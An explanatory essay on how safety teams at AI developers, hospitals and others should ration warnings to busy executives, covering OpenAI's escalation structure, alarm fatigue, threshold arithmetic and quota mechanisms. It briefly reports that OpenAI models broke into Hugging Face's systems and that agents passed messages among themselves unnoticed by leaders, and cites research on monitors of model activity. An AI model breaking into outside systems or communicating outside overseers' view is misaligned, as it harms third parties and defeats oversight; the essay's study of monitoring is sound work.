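# Rationing safety warnings for decision-makers with limited attention

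## How a safety concern reaches the people who can act on it

Companies that build advanced AI systems use staff and software to look for signs that a system is dangerous or misbehaving. Hospitals and intelligence agencies do the same for their own hazards. All of them find more possible problems than the people in charge have time to examine, so someone in between has to choose how many to pass on, which ones, and in what form. A *warning* is a message that something harmful may happen or is happening, sent to someone who could act on it. *Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act, and *triage* means sorting concerns by urgency and seriousness before anyone acts on them.

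Suppose an engineer on call at an AI developer gets a page from an automated monitor at three in the morning. A model under test, in an environment with no internet connection, seems to have contacted an outside server. The same alert came four times last month, and each time the cause was a badly configured tool. She can stop the test herself and lose a night of computing. To halt every other run of the same model or tell the server's owner, she has to wake an executive, who will have to decide half asleep from two lines of text. If the tool is to blame again, the executive may be slower to pick up next time. If she lets the executive sleep and the model really is out, several more hours will pass before anyone can halt the other runs or warn the server's owner.

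OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out a rule for stopping tests in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to the page. That would be a *default action*, which happens automatically if nobody answers a warning in time. Under OpenAI's rule, the engineer would stop the test if she were in doubt, but she would still have to decide about the phone call.

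Suppose her team logs 100 concerns in a month and 5 of them are serious. The *base rate*, the share of all concerns that are serious, is 5 percent. The team passes 20 of the 100 to an executive, and 4 of those turn out to be serious. The other 16 are *false alarms*, warnings about something that turns out not to need action, like the badly configured tool. The fifth serious concern is a *miss*, a serious problem that nobody passed on. The *positive predictive value* of the team's warnings, the share that turn out to be serious, is 4 in 20, or 20 percent. The *threshold* is the level of evidence or severity above which the team passes a concern on, for instance "call if a model has reached the internet." A lower threshold might have caught the fifth serious concern, but it would probably have added false alarms.

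Two terms come from hospital software. An *interruptive alert* stops the reader's work until she responds, like the box that appears when a doctor orders a drug the patient is allergic to. An *override* is dismissing an alert and going ahead with the action it warned about, as when the doctor closes the box and signs the order.

### The chain at one AI developer

OpenAI has published enough about its structure for readers to trace a safety concern from its source to the top of the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law on advanced AI, lists several sources: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users, notice from regulators or the press, and review of activity on and off the company's platform.

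Automated monitoring now takes a lot of computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new classifiers check every token (a word or piece of a word) during training, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. Somebody has to look at each serious flag the classifiers produce.

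The on-call responder reviews the flag first. If she cannot dismiss it, staff follow the company's incident response plan. They decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. Companies usually then put one person, an incident lead, in charge. Response teams work out the cause, scope and damage, and contain the problem if necessary. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI acknowledged that new kinds of behavior by AI agents do not always fit the usual safety or security categories. It was therefore defining what triggers escalation at each level of severity, naming the teams that must take part, and clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The need for this clarification suggests that responders had not always known whom to ask.

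The next step is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders from different parts of the company. Most of its published duties concern planned releases, not emergencies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on the safeguards around it. The group reads both and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions. For a risk that develops quickly, staff can request a fast track, and the group's chair coordinates with the company's leadership on an immediate response. A concern can therefore reach the group in a report it was already going to read or, as the engineer's alert would have to, in an unexpected urgent request.

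The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'."

The board's Safety and Security Committee is at the top and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. These are strong powers, but committee members can ask for a report only on something they have reason to ask about. Any employee may also report a suspected breach of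 the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI undertakes to track and investigate such reports.

Parts of this structure may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement would add to the documents somebody has to read.

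### Three ways a warning fails

If the engineer's alert was real and the company did not act in time, the concern may have stopped before it reached executives. She may have decided not to call, the incident lead may have classed the event as routine, or a summary may have left out the detail that mattered. Something like this seems to have happened before the Hugging Face break-in. AI agents were leaving messages for one another, and by OpenAI's account the significance of those messages was "not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. Sending executives fewer warnings cannot help when the concern never reaches them. The remedy is to improve the route with fixed triggers that leave less to a tired responder's judgment, a second channel around a reluctant manager, and a default pause.

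A warning can also reach an executive but be missed because of the volume of other messages. If it arrives on the same morning as thirty others, the executive may skim it or never open it. This is a *crowded-out warning*. Plausible remedies include sending fewer warnings, dropping repeats, putting the most serious ones first, and writing them so that a hurried reader can see what to do.

An *overruled warning* is one that the executive read, understood and rejected. She may have been right. OpenAI's framework allows for such decisions by letting leadership accept remaining risk against the advisory group's advice. If she was wrong, a shorter queue would not have helped, because she had already given the warning her full attention. The outcome might have been different if the evidence had been stronger, if she had been required to give written reasons, or if someone else could have reversed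 her decision, as OpenAI's board can.

These remedies can work against each other. If a safety team lowers its threshold for passing concerns up, more real ones reach the executive, but the executive also has more to read. Raising the threshold has the opposite effects. A team that misreads the failure can easily make things worse. The three failures are easy to confuse because they look the same to the engineer, who sees only that she raised a concern and nothing happened.

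Records help distinguish a warning that was overruled from one that never got proper attention. They need to show whether the message arrived, whether the recipient opened it, and what reason she gave for rejecting it. OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports made to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, which covers part of the chain near the top. Lower down, a decision not to make a phone call leaves no trace unless someone logs it. Some cases will stay unclear even with good records. If an executive rejects a warning after reading it for ten seconds, the records will show that she overruled it, but she may have done so only because twenty more were waiting.

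### Why readers stop responding

Warnings can crowd each other out because readers have limited attention. Herbert Simon, the economist and theorist of organizations, argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so plenty of information means a shortage of attention. Each warning takes up the reader's attention, while the sender bears little of the burden. A false alarm can take as long to read as a real one, because the reader has to look into it to find out which it is.

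*Alarm fatigue* is a weaker or slower response to warnings after exposure to many of them. Most research on it comes from hospitals and clinics. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two proposed causes. The first is overload, in which a reader gets more information than she has the time or mental capacity to sort, and misses useful messages along with useless ones. The second is desensitization, in which a reader who has seen the same alert many times gradually stops reacting to it, even if she gets few other alerts.

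Overload and desensitization need different remedies. An organization can address overload by cutting uninformative alerts or reducing recipients' other work. It can address desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance so that they seem new. A redesigned message would do little for an overloaded executive, but a desensitized one might respond to it even if the number of messages stayed the same.

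Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations, overload and desensitization, on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting any reminder fell by 30 percent. It fell by a further 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. However, the number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so the reminders, rather than the amount of work, seemed to wear clinicians down. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined, but the researchers found no such pattern.

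This does not rule out desensitization. The test covered only six new reminders and 46 clinicians, and an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also counted repeated reminders as evidence of overload because repeats tend to carry little information. But repetition is also supposed to cause desensitization, so the same result could support that explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which does not fit a simple overload explanation well.

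False alarms also make people distrust the system, which is different from exhaustion or habit. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, describes a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms erode trust until staff disregard a real one. Staff who do this may be alert but have learned that most alarms are wrong. A high override rate therefore does not by itself prove fatigue. In the research that Ancker and colleagues summarize, clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of alerts, often with good reason.

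### Operators and leaders

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who routinely handle alarms at work. The studies that Michels and colleagues reviewed include eleven of nurses, five of mixed groups of hospital staff, and several laboratory experiments with people from outside medicine, such as university students. A bedside nurse hears frequent alarms of a few known types and can often check one by looking at the patient. The typical clinician in the New York study received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

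An executive at an AI developer, by contrast, receives few safety warnings. Each is about something different, and she may not learn for months, if ever, whether one was right. So the hospital findings probably apply best to the on-call engineer, whose pages come often and in familiar forms, and progressively less well to people higher in the company.

An executive who seldom sees the same warning twice seems unlikely to become desensitized to it, though a monthly risk report in an unchanging format might have that effect. Overload is more plausible, but much of her load comes from budgets, product launches and lawsuits, so halving the number of safety warnings might free very little of her attention. Trust is even harder to predict. An executive who gets six warnings a year can't learn how often they are right, as a nurse can from thousands of alarms, and may judge the next one largely by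 who sent it or how the last one turned out.

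## The arithmetic of how many warnings a busy reader can use

Even a correct warning takes up the executive's time, so a safety team has to weigh the harm the warning might prevent against what she would otherwise do with that time.

### When a warning is worth sending

Let p be the probability that a concern is real, and L the damage that a real problem does if nobody acts. Acting costs C and averts D, which may be all of L or only part of it. Reading the warning uses attention worth A. If the team keeps quiet, the company can expect to lose p × L. If the team escalates and the executive acts, the company pays C + A for certain and still expects to lose p × (L − D). Escalating is cheaper when

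p × D > C + A.

In words, the team should escalate when the probability of the problem times the loss that acting would avert exceeds the cost of acting plus the value of the attention used. L drops out, so a disaster that nobody can prevent or lessen does not justify a phone call, however bad it is.

Suppose the engineer with the 3 a.m. alert knows that halting every run of the model costs $40,000. If the model has escaped, halting the runs tonight instead of in the morning averts $1 million of damage. If the executive's half hour is worth $10,000, the engineer should call whenever she thinks the chance that the model has escaped is above 5 percent. If the executive is already handling another emergency and her half hour is worth $160,000, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

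The value of attention changes this way because it depends on what each warning displaces. On a quiet day, a warning displaces some routine email. As the day fills up, each further warning displaces something more important, until reading one warning means leaving another unread. A is then the loss that the executive would have averted by reading the unread warning. Messages from other teams also raise A, and the sender often cannot see them.

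The form of the warning also matters. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) describes a way to estimate how disruptive an alert will be to a computer user. The designer rates how disruptive each kind of alert would be in each of the user's possible states of attention, then averages those ratings according to how likely each state is, given the evidence. An alert that interrupts the user is more disruptive than a notice that appears and fades by itself. By the same reasoning, a concern too weak to justify a phone call may still justify a line in a weekly summary.

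If the executive can check a warning before acting on it, a false alarm takes up only her attention. The company then pays C only for real problems, and the condition becomes p × (D − C) > A. With the same figures, the engineer's bar falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent when the executive is free, but only from 20 to about 17 percent when she is busy.

### Four hundred concerns and ten readings

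Suppose a safety team logs 400 concerns in a quarter and 8 of them are serious, a base rate of 2 percent. The team can choose between two warning thresholds. The loose one catches 90 percent of the serious concerns and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 392. That produces about 46 warnings, of which 7.2 are serious on average, or 16 percent. The strict one catches 60 percent of the serious concerns and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. That produces about 9 warnings, of which 4.8 are serious on average, or 55 percent.

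If the executive had time to examine every warning, the loose threshold would be better, because she would find 7.2 real problems instead of 4.8. But suppose she can examine only 10 warnings a quarter and picks them at random. She then finds 1.6 real problems under the loose threshold, but all 4.8 under the strict one, because she can read that whole list. The loose threshold finds more real problems only if she can examine more than about 31 warnings, three times as many as she has time for.

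The loose list is so diluted because the base rate is low. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which multiplies the odds against a problem by the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss. At a base rate of 2 percent, the odds are 49 to 1 against. If a false alarm did as much harm as a miss, the team should pass on only evidence at least 49 times likelier to come from a serious concern than from a harmless one. If a miss did ten times as much harm, evidence about 5 times likelier would be enough. In the experiments the paper reviews, people who set thresholds by judgment often adjusted too little for base rates and for the relative harm of the two errors.

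The strict and loose thresholds are about equally good at telling real concerns from harmless ones. Meyer and Kuchar's measure of that ability, d′, is about 2.6 for both. It converts the share of real cases caught and the share of harmless cases flagged into distances on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. The strict threshold sets a higher cutoff on the same scale, so a team that can apply it has most of what it needs to rank the warnings that the loose threshold produces.

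The simplest ranking has two levels. The team sends all 46 warnings but marks the 9 that also pass the strict threshold. The executive reads those first, uses her one remaining reading on any of the others, and finds about 4.9 real problems. A finer ranking does slightly better. The table shows the average number of real problems she finds, assuming the team's scores for serious and harmless concerns follow two bell curves with means 2.6 apart.

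| Warnings she can examine | Loose list, picked at random | Strict list | Loose list, read from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 31 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 46 (all) | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

When the executive can read only ten warnings, ranking them gives the full benefit of the strict threshold. It also keeps the other 2.4 real problems on the list, in case the executive has more time one month or somebody else can read further down.

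This works only if the executive doesn't have to search the list for the top-ranked warnings. Suppose glancing at a title takes a tenth as long as examining a warning. Glancing at 46 titles then uses up nearly five of her ten readings, and she finds about 3.8 real problems, fewer than under the strict threshold. So the team should sort the warnings before sending any, and store the lower-ranked ones where nobody has to look at them.

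Reading from the top also assumes that nothing happens until the executive reads. If software acts by itself on near-certain cases, as with an automatic pause, her attention is better spent on less certain ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) covers systems that accept high-scoring cases automatically, reject low-scoring ones, and send the rest to human reviewers who are always right. With a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to review the cases closest to 50 percent, provided both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a needless pause, a review is most useful at around 10 percent.

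### Budgets for attention

An *attention budget* is a fixed number of warnings that a reader may receive in a given period. Engineers built one into software for a 2021 competition, in which about 100 participants submitted AI agents to run a simulated electricity network. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. An agent could warn a human operator that it was about to lose control of the network, but each alarm used one point of the operator's attention budget. The budget refilled at 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than one point could not raise an alarm. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

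An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. It earned the most points at 35 minutes, which would leave the operator time to study the problem, and a third less if it named the wrong part of the network. An agent scored 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid alarm.

The winning agent sent fewer alarms than the runner-up, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78. It was almost never short of budget, while the runner-up had less than one point left 10 percent of the time. The winner gave valid warning of 5 of its 8 blackouts and the runner-up 4 of 8. In one scenario the runner-up used its last point more than an hour before its blackout, too early to count, and could not warn again. These are small differences across 24 simulated weeks, and no human operator took part.

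The winner saved alarms by searching for a way to relieve an overloaded line before raising an alarm about it. Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever the network had lost a line and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios. With a skilled agent, it did so in only 10, partly because it used the alarm budget on overloads that the agent then fixed. A safety team could similarly waste an executive's attention by escalating problems that the incident lead is about to solve.

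### Thresholds set from a false-alarm budget

More recently, researchers have often set the warning threshold to keep false alarms within the number readers can tolerate. They then measure success by *recall*, the share of real problems caught, at that threshold.

Converting false-alarm rates into daily counts is a useful first step. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers an industrial detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. Staff get about 3 false alarms a day if it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal readings, and about 29 if it wrongly flags 1 percent.

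A limit on false alarms can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated cyberattacks on a network modelled on Google's. Software that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73 percent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, it found 1 percent. Software that combined weak signals about the same person or machine, giving more weight to rare signals, found 49 percent within a limit of 10 a day. A version that also spread suspicion between linked people and machines found 65 percent within a limit of one. The simulation recorded every event and identity, which favors software that combines signals. On one set of real login records, Canale's detectors found the intruders within the limit only once.

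When Canale made the simulated network ten times larger, recall within the same budget fell by half. A larger system produces more harmless events, but the analysts have no more time to review them. An AI developer that ran ten times as many agents under the same monitors would have the same problem, unless the monitors became more accurate or the company hired more readers.

Raising the budget increases recall, but unevenly. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, recall was 26 percent with a review budget of 1 percent, 44 percent at both 5 and 10 percent, and 69 percent at 20 percent. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), Xu and Sankar used microphones to detect cars approaching from around blind corners. Their system caught 88 percent at 107 false alarms an hour and 93 percent at 262. The test had only 42 hidden approaches, so accepting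 155 more false alarms an hour meant catching about two more cars. The false alarm rates are rough because they come from about six minutes of recordings without a hidden car.

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, tried to predict when share prices would begin to accelerate abnormally. With thresholds set for half, one and two false alerts per stock per year, the system caught 11.5, 24.1 and 42.5 percent of these episodes. The actual false alert rates were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, so the thresholds only roughly met their targets.

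The actual false-alarm rate can be much further from the budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an AI model's internal activity, alone or together with its visible text. With false-alarm budgets of 5 and 10 percent, the combined monitors caught 64 and 74 percent of high-stakes inputs in one test, and 72 and 78 percent of upcoming refusals in another. In a third test, agents met malicious instructions hidden in the results of their tools. There, a 10 percent budget produced false-alarm rates of 19 to 20 percent, and with a 5 percent budget no monitor caught more than 2 of 38 cases. An executive who had agreed to the 10 percent budget would have received about twice as many false alarms as expected.

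Gao also shows how a budget can go wrong if it uses the wrong unit. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, then checking a harmless task ten times gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of at least one false alarm. The reader has to deal with the whole task, so the budget should be set per task rather than per check.

### When readers stop complying

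So far the executive has responded to every warning she reads. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) starts with a reader who does not. If attention is unlimited and acting prevents the whole loss, the escalation rule reduces to the one weather forecasters have long used: warn when p exceeds C/L. Roulston and Smith apply this rule to Aesop's fable. Responding costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, so C is $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

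Roulston and Smith therefore made compliance depend on the threshold. In their simplest version, the compliance rate equals the threshold, so people warned of every risk above 30 percent comply 30 percent of the time. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and acting costs almost nothing, warnings issued above a threshold t avert a share t × (1 − t²) of all losses. A threshold of 10 percent averts only 10 percent of losses because people rarely comply, while a threshold of 90 percent averts 17 percent because most events come without a warning. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 percent, which averts 38 percent. The British Met Office was using a threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather, far above what the usual C/L rule would suggest.

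The gain from raising the threshold depends heavily on the audience. When C/L was 1 percent, confident forecasts were common and users were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30 percent, and it cut expected costs by more than half compared with warning at 1 percent. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, the best threshold cut expected costs by less than 5 percent, because such users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can almost never give. A safety team at an AI developer may well face the same problem, since its evidence is seldom conclusive. If so, it would gain more from better evidence than from a higher threshold.

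Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curves and acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood. Only experiments can measure how much false alarms reduce trust. But in the example of the 400 concerns, even an executive with unlimited time does better with the strict list if she follows up the loose list's warnings less than two-thirds as often as the strict list's, because 4.8 is two-thirds of 7.2.

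Their own remedy is for forecasters to state probabilities, so that the reader can make the decision herself. A bare warning depends on hidden assumptions about her costs and her patience with false alarms. Probabilities suit a reader with one forecast to consider, but an executive who received 400 of them would still need someone to decide which ten she saw.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations require probabilities that safety teams often do not have. The engineer can estimate the chance that her alert is false because she has seen it four times before, but nobody has such a record for a new kind of behavior. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms within 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One of Gao's tests had 23, so the monitor set no threshold and raised no alarms. Serious cases are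 even scarcer. With 8 a quarter, a threshold that catches 90 percent of them catches two or three more than one that catches 60 percent, and the team may never learn about the ones it missed.

A ranking can also fail without anyone noticing. In the second half of 2010, a version of Singh's model trained on all the available data ranked a stock about to enter an abnormal episode above a quiet one only 14 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Someone reading that list from the top would have done worse than by picking at random. A check for unusual input data would not have caught the problem.

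The example also treats the 8 serious concerns as separate problems, but they may all be symptoms of one flaw in one model, in which case the team needs to find only one of them. If each symptom independently had a 60 percent chance of passing the strict threshold, the team would almost certainly catch at least one and would have little reason to use the loose threshold. But if all eight looked harmless for the same reason, the team could miss them all. Related concerns also make a ranking less useful, because the top ten may all be reports of the same problem. The team should group related concerns first and then rank the groups.

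Catastrophic losses cause a different problem. If acting could avert $10 billion of damage and costs $10,000 including attention, then under the rule the team should escalate anything with a probability above one in a million. Probably all 400 concerns would qualify, but the executive could still read only ten. Ranking them by p × D would make the order depend on guesses about tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion outranks an even chance of losing $10 million, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance does not, and few people can tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

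Minimizing the average loss may also be the wrong goal. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on average one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. To minimize the average loss, the forecaster should accept false alarms on 8 percent of harmless days, which catches about 47 percent of the events. To limit the loss in the worst 1 percent of months, the forecaster should accept them on 23 percent of harmless days, which catches about 75 percent. The gap widens as events become rarer. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe should therefore tolerate more false alarms than minimizing its average loss would justify, up to the number its executives can read. Stephenson's example also assumes that every missed event causes the same loss and that the user can carry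 on afterwards. A company that a single miss could ruin cannot count on those assumptions.

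## When several teams compete for the same reader

In the example of the 400 concerns, one safety team wrote to the executive, and she could read ten warnings a quarter, which was enough to cover the team's strict list. Suppose five teams now write to her, each using the same strict threshold. Each sends about 9 warnings a quarter, so she gets about 44 and still reads ten, picked at random. More than three-quarters of the warnings go unread, even though no team has loosened its threshold.

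The problem gets worse when teams decide whether to send more warnings. Each extra warning slightly reduces the chance that the reader gets to any of the others, four-fifths of which come from other teams. A team that counts only its own problems gains by sending any warning with more than an 11 percent chance of being serious. The company gains only if the chance is above 55 percent, the average for the warnings already in the pile. With a single team, the two thresholds would be the same, because the team would crowd out only its own warnings.

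### Charging for attention

Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, treat a reader's attention as a common resource, like a fishery open to every boat. Their main example is junk mail, nearly half of which Americans threw away unopened. In their model, every sender pays the same cost, γ, to send a message. The reader cannot tell what a message contains until she opens it, so she opens φ of the n messages at random. Senders keep joining until the last one only just covers its cost:

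(φ / n) × π(n) = γ,

where π(n) is what the nth sender gains if the reader opens its message.

Suppose 100 teams could each send the executive one message, and each message costs $10 in staff time to write. One team would gain $1,000 from being read, the next $990, and so on down to $10. If she reads ten messages picked at random, about 91 teams will write to her. They will spend about $900 in total, and the ten messages she reads will be worth about $5,500 to the teams that sent them.

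Now the company charges each team's budget a further $90 per message. Only 50 teams write, the ten messages she reads are together worth $7,500, and the writing costs $500 in total. If the company divides the $4,500 in fees equally among all 100 teams, no team is worse off than before. The keenest teams pay more, but their chance of being read rises from 11 to 20 percent. The teams that drop out get $45 each, at least as much as they were making by writing.

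Without the refund, the teams together would keep only $2,500, compared with about $4,500 before the charge. Companies often ration attention with forms and approvals, and nobody can refund the hours spent on those. Paperwork that serves no other purpose would leave these teams worse off, even if the executive got better messages.

Paperwork is more useful when it saves the reader work. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) argues that raising the cost of sending messages shifts screening from readers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. For example, if the engineer has to check for a badly configured tool before she calls the executive, the executive doesn't have to ask about it.

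In Van Zandt's model, senders also choose whom to write to, and a small charge makes them drop the readers least likely to care. A team that used to copy a warning to six executives might send it only to the two who could act on it, and those two would get fewer irrelevant messages from other teams. If senders know their readers well enough, all the senders can gain even if the charge isn't refunded. Van Zandt's working paper of the same title adds that most, but not all, readers gain too.

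In Van Zandt's model, readers can process a fixed number of messages, while in Anderson and de Palma's, the reader decides how many to open based on how useful messages are on average. A charge that keeps out the least useful messages can therefore lead her to open more. Without one, a team that pads its reports makes her less willing to open any team's. Kong and Konstan (2024), in *The challenge of organizational bulk email systems*, apply similar reasoning inside an organization. Their model includes a reputation for each mailing channel, shared by everyone who sends through it.

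A charge does harm if the reader has attention to spare. In that case Anderson and de Palma recommend a subsidy, because senders ignore what the reader would gain from hearing more. A company should check that its executive's queue is full before making escalation harder.

Charging teams to send messages can also favor the wrong messages, because it selects the senders who most want to be read. Anderson and de Palma compare this to Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. A product team asking for a bigger budget may want the executive's attention more than a safety team with a vague worry about a model, and in that case it would outbid them.

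Letting the executive decide how hard she is to reach has a similar flaw. In the model, readers who can opt out or set their own price keep out too many messages, because they ignore what the senders lose. With safety warnings, much of the loss would fall on users and other companies, and she might ignore their losses too.

### Why "urgent" stops meaning anything

The executive would rather choose messages by their labels than at random, but the teams write the labels. Suppose a team has 20 issues, of which 2 are urgent. If it marks only those two, she knows exactly which to read. If it also marks half of the other 18, a marked issue has an 18 percent chance of being urgent. If it marks all 20, the chance is 10 percent, the same as if she picked at random.

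A team can exaggerate just because it cares more about its own issues than the executive does. Economists study this with models of *cheap talk*, meaning claims that a team can make freely and the reader cannot check. If the executive knows a team exaggerates, she discounts what it tells her. The team then exaggerates more to compensate, and she discounts more heavily.

A team that exaggerates only mildly can still communicate severity on a coarse scale. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) describes a standard case from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In a version applied to warnings, severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the team wants the executive to treat each issue as 0.1 worse than it is. She cannot trust an exact score, but she can trust a two-level scale that divides at 0.3. She treats a "low" issue as 0.15 and a "high"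 one as 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If an issue is at exactly 0.3, the team wants her to act as if it were 0.4, which is halfway between her two responses, so either label serves the team equally well. It prefers "low" for issues below 0.3 and "high" for those above.

Even this honest scale puts 70 percent of issues in the top class, so it hardly helps a reader who has only ten readings. If the team wants to add more than 0.25, no scale works, and the reader may as well ignore the labels.

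### Quotas

One remedy is to limit how often a team may use the top label. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people who vote on a question and may care about it strongly or mildly. If strong feelings count for more, both will always claim to have them. But if they vote on two questions and each may claim strong feelings on only one, each person's claim shows which question matters more to them.

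In the general version, each sender's reports must match the known frequency of each kind of case. A team whose issues are urgent 10 percent of the time must mark 10 percent of them urgent. If it wastes a mark on a harmless issue, it may have to leave an urgent one unmarked, so it does best by being as truthful as the quota allows. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) shows that quotas remain the best rule even when the reader is unsure what the sender wants. The executive therefore doesn't need to work out each team's biases.

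A fixed quota is a problem because the number of urgent issues varies. Suppose a team has 20 independent issues a quarter, each with a 10 percent chance of being urgent, and a quota of 2. In 32 percent of quarters, three or more issues are urgent and the quota is too small. Across all quarters, about 26 percent of urgent issues don't fit within the quota. In another 39 percent of quarters, fewer than two issues are urgent, and a team that has to use its whole quota must mark at least one non-urgent issue as urgent.

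Pooling the teams' quotas reduces the loss. Ten such teams have 200 issues between them, and a joint quota of 20 shuts out only about 8 percent of the urgent ones. The joint quota is too small more often than a single team's, in about 44 percent of quarters, but usually by only a few issues. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced misreports is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of issues, so ten times as many issues cut it to about a third. Giving each team its own quota of 3 would shut out nearly as few, about 10 percent, but the executive could then get 30 marked issues instead of 20.

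However, each team has a reason to use up a joint quota before the others do, so someone has to choose between them. A team could instead pool its own issues over several quarters, but then a new emergency may come after it has used its last mark, as happened to the runner-up in the power-network competition.

Pooling also doesn't correct a misjudged base rate. If 15 percent of issues are really urgent, a quota of 20 "urgent" marks for 200 issues leaves out about a third of the urgent ones. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) show in *Quota Mechanisms* that one error can lead to others, which they call a "cascade of lies." A team with no "urgent" marks left might label an urgent issue "important," which pushes an important one down to "routine."

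The damage is limited, at least when the quota is nearly right. In one of Ball and Kattwinkel's examples, a doctor must keep to a quota when prescribing three drugs to 200 patients. If the quota matches the needs of the wider population, on average at most 10 percent of her patients get the wrong drug. With many patients, a quota that understates the need for one drug by a percentage point gives fewer than 2 percent of them the wrong drug. No other rule can guarantee smaller errors without using payments.

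### When many issues become urgent at once

All these figures assume that issues become urgent independently. Suppose instead that in nine quarters out of ten each issue has a 5 percent chance of being urgent, and in the tenth a flaw in a widely used model raises the chance to 55 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but a quota of 2 for 20 issues shuts out 49 percent of the urgent ones. Pooling 200 issues under a quota of 20 lowers this only to 45 percent, because the flaw affects every team at the same time. Under the smaller quota, over 90 percent of the loss comes in the quarters with the flaw, when the executive most needs to hear from the teams.

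A team that sees only separate symptoms will run out of marks, unless it recognizes the common cause and reports it with one mark. Jackson and Sonnenschein's version for more than two senders could make this worse. To prevent collusion, it tests whether the senders' reports are related in ways that chance would not explain, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. Teams that honestly reported symptoms of the same flaw could fail that test.

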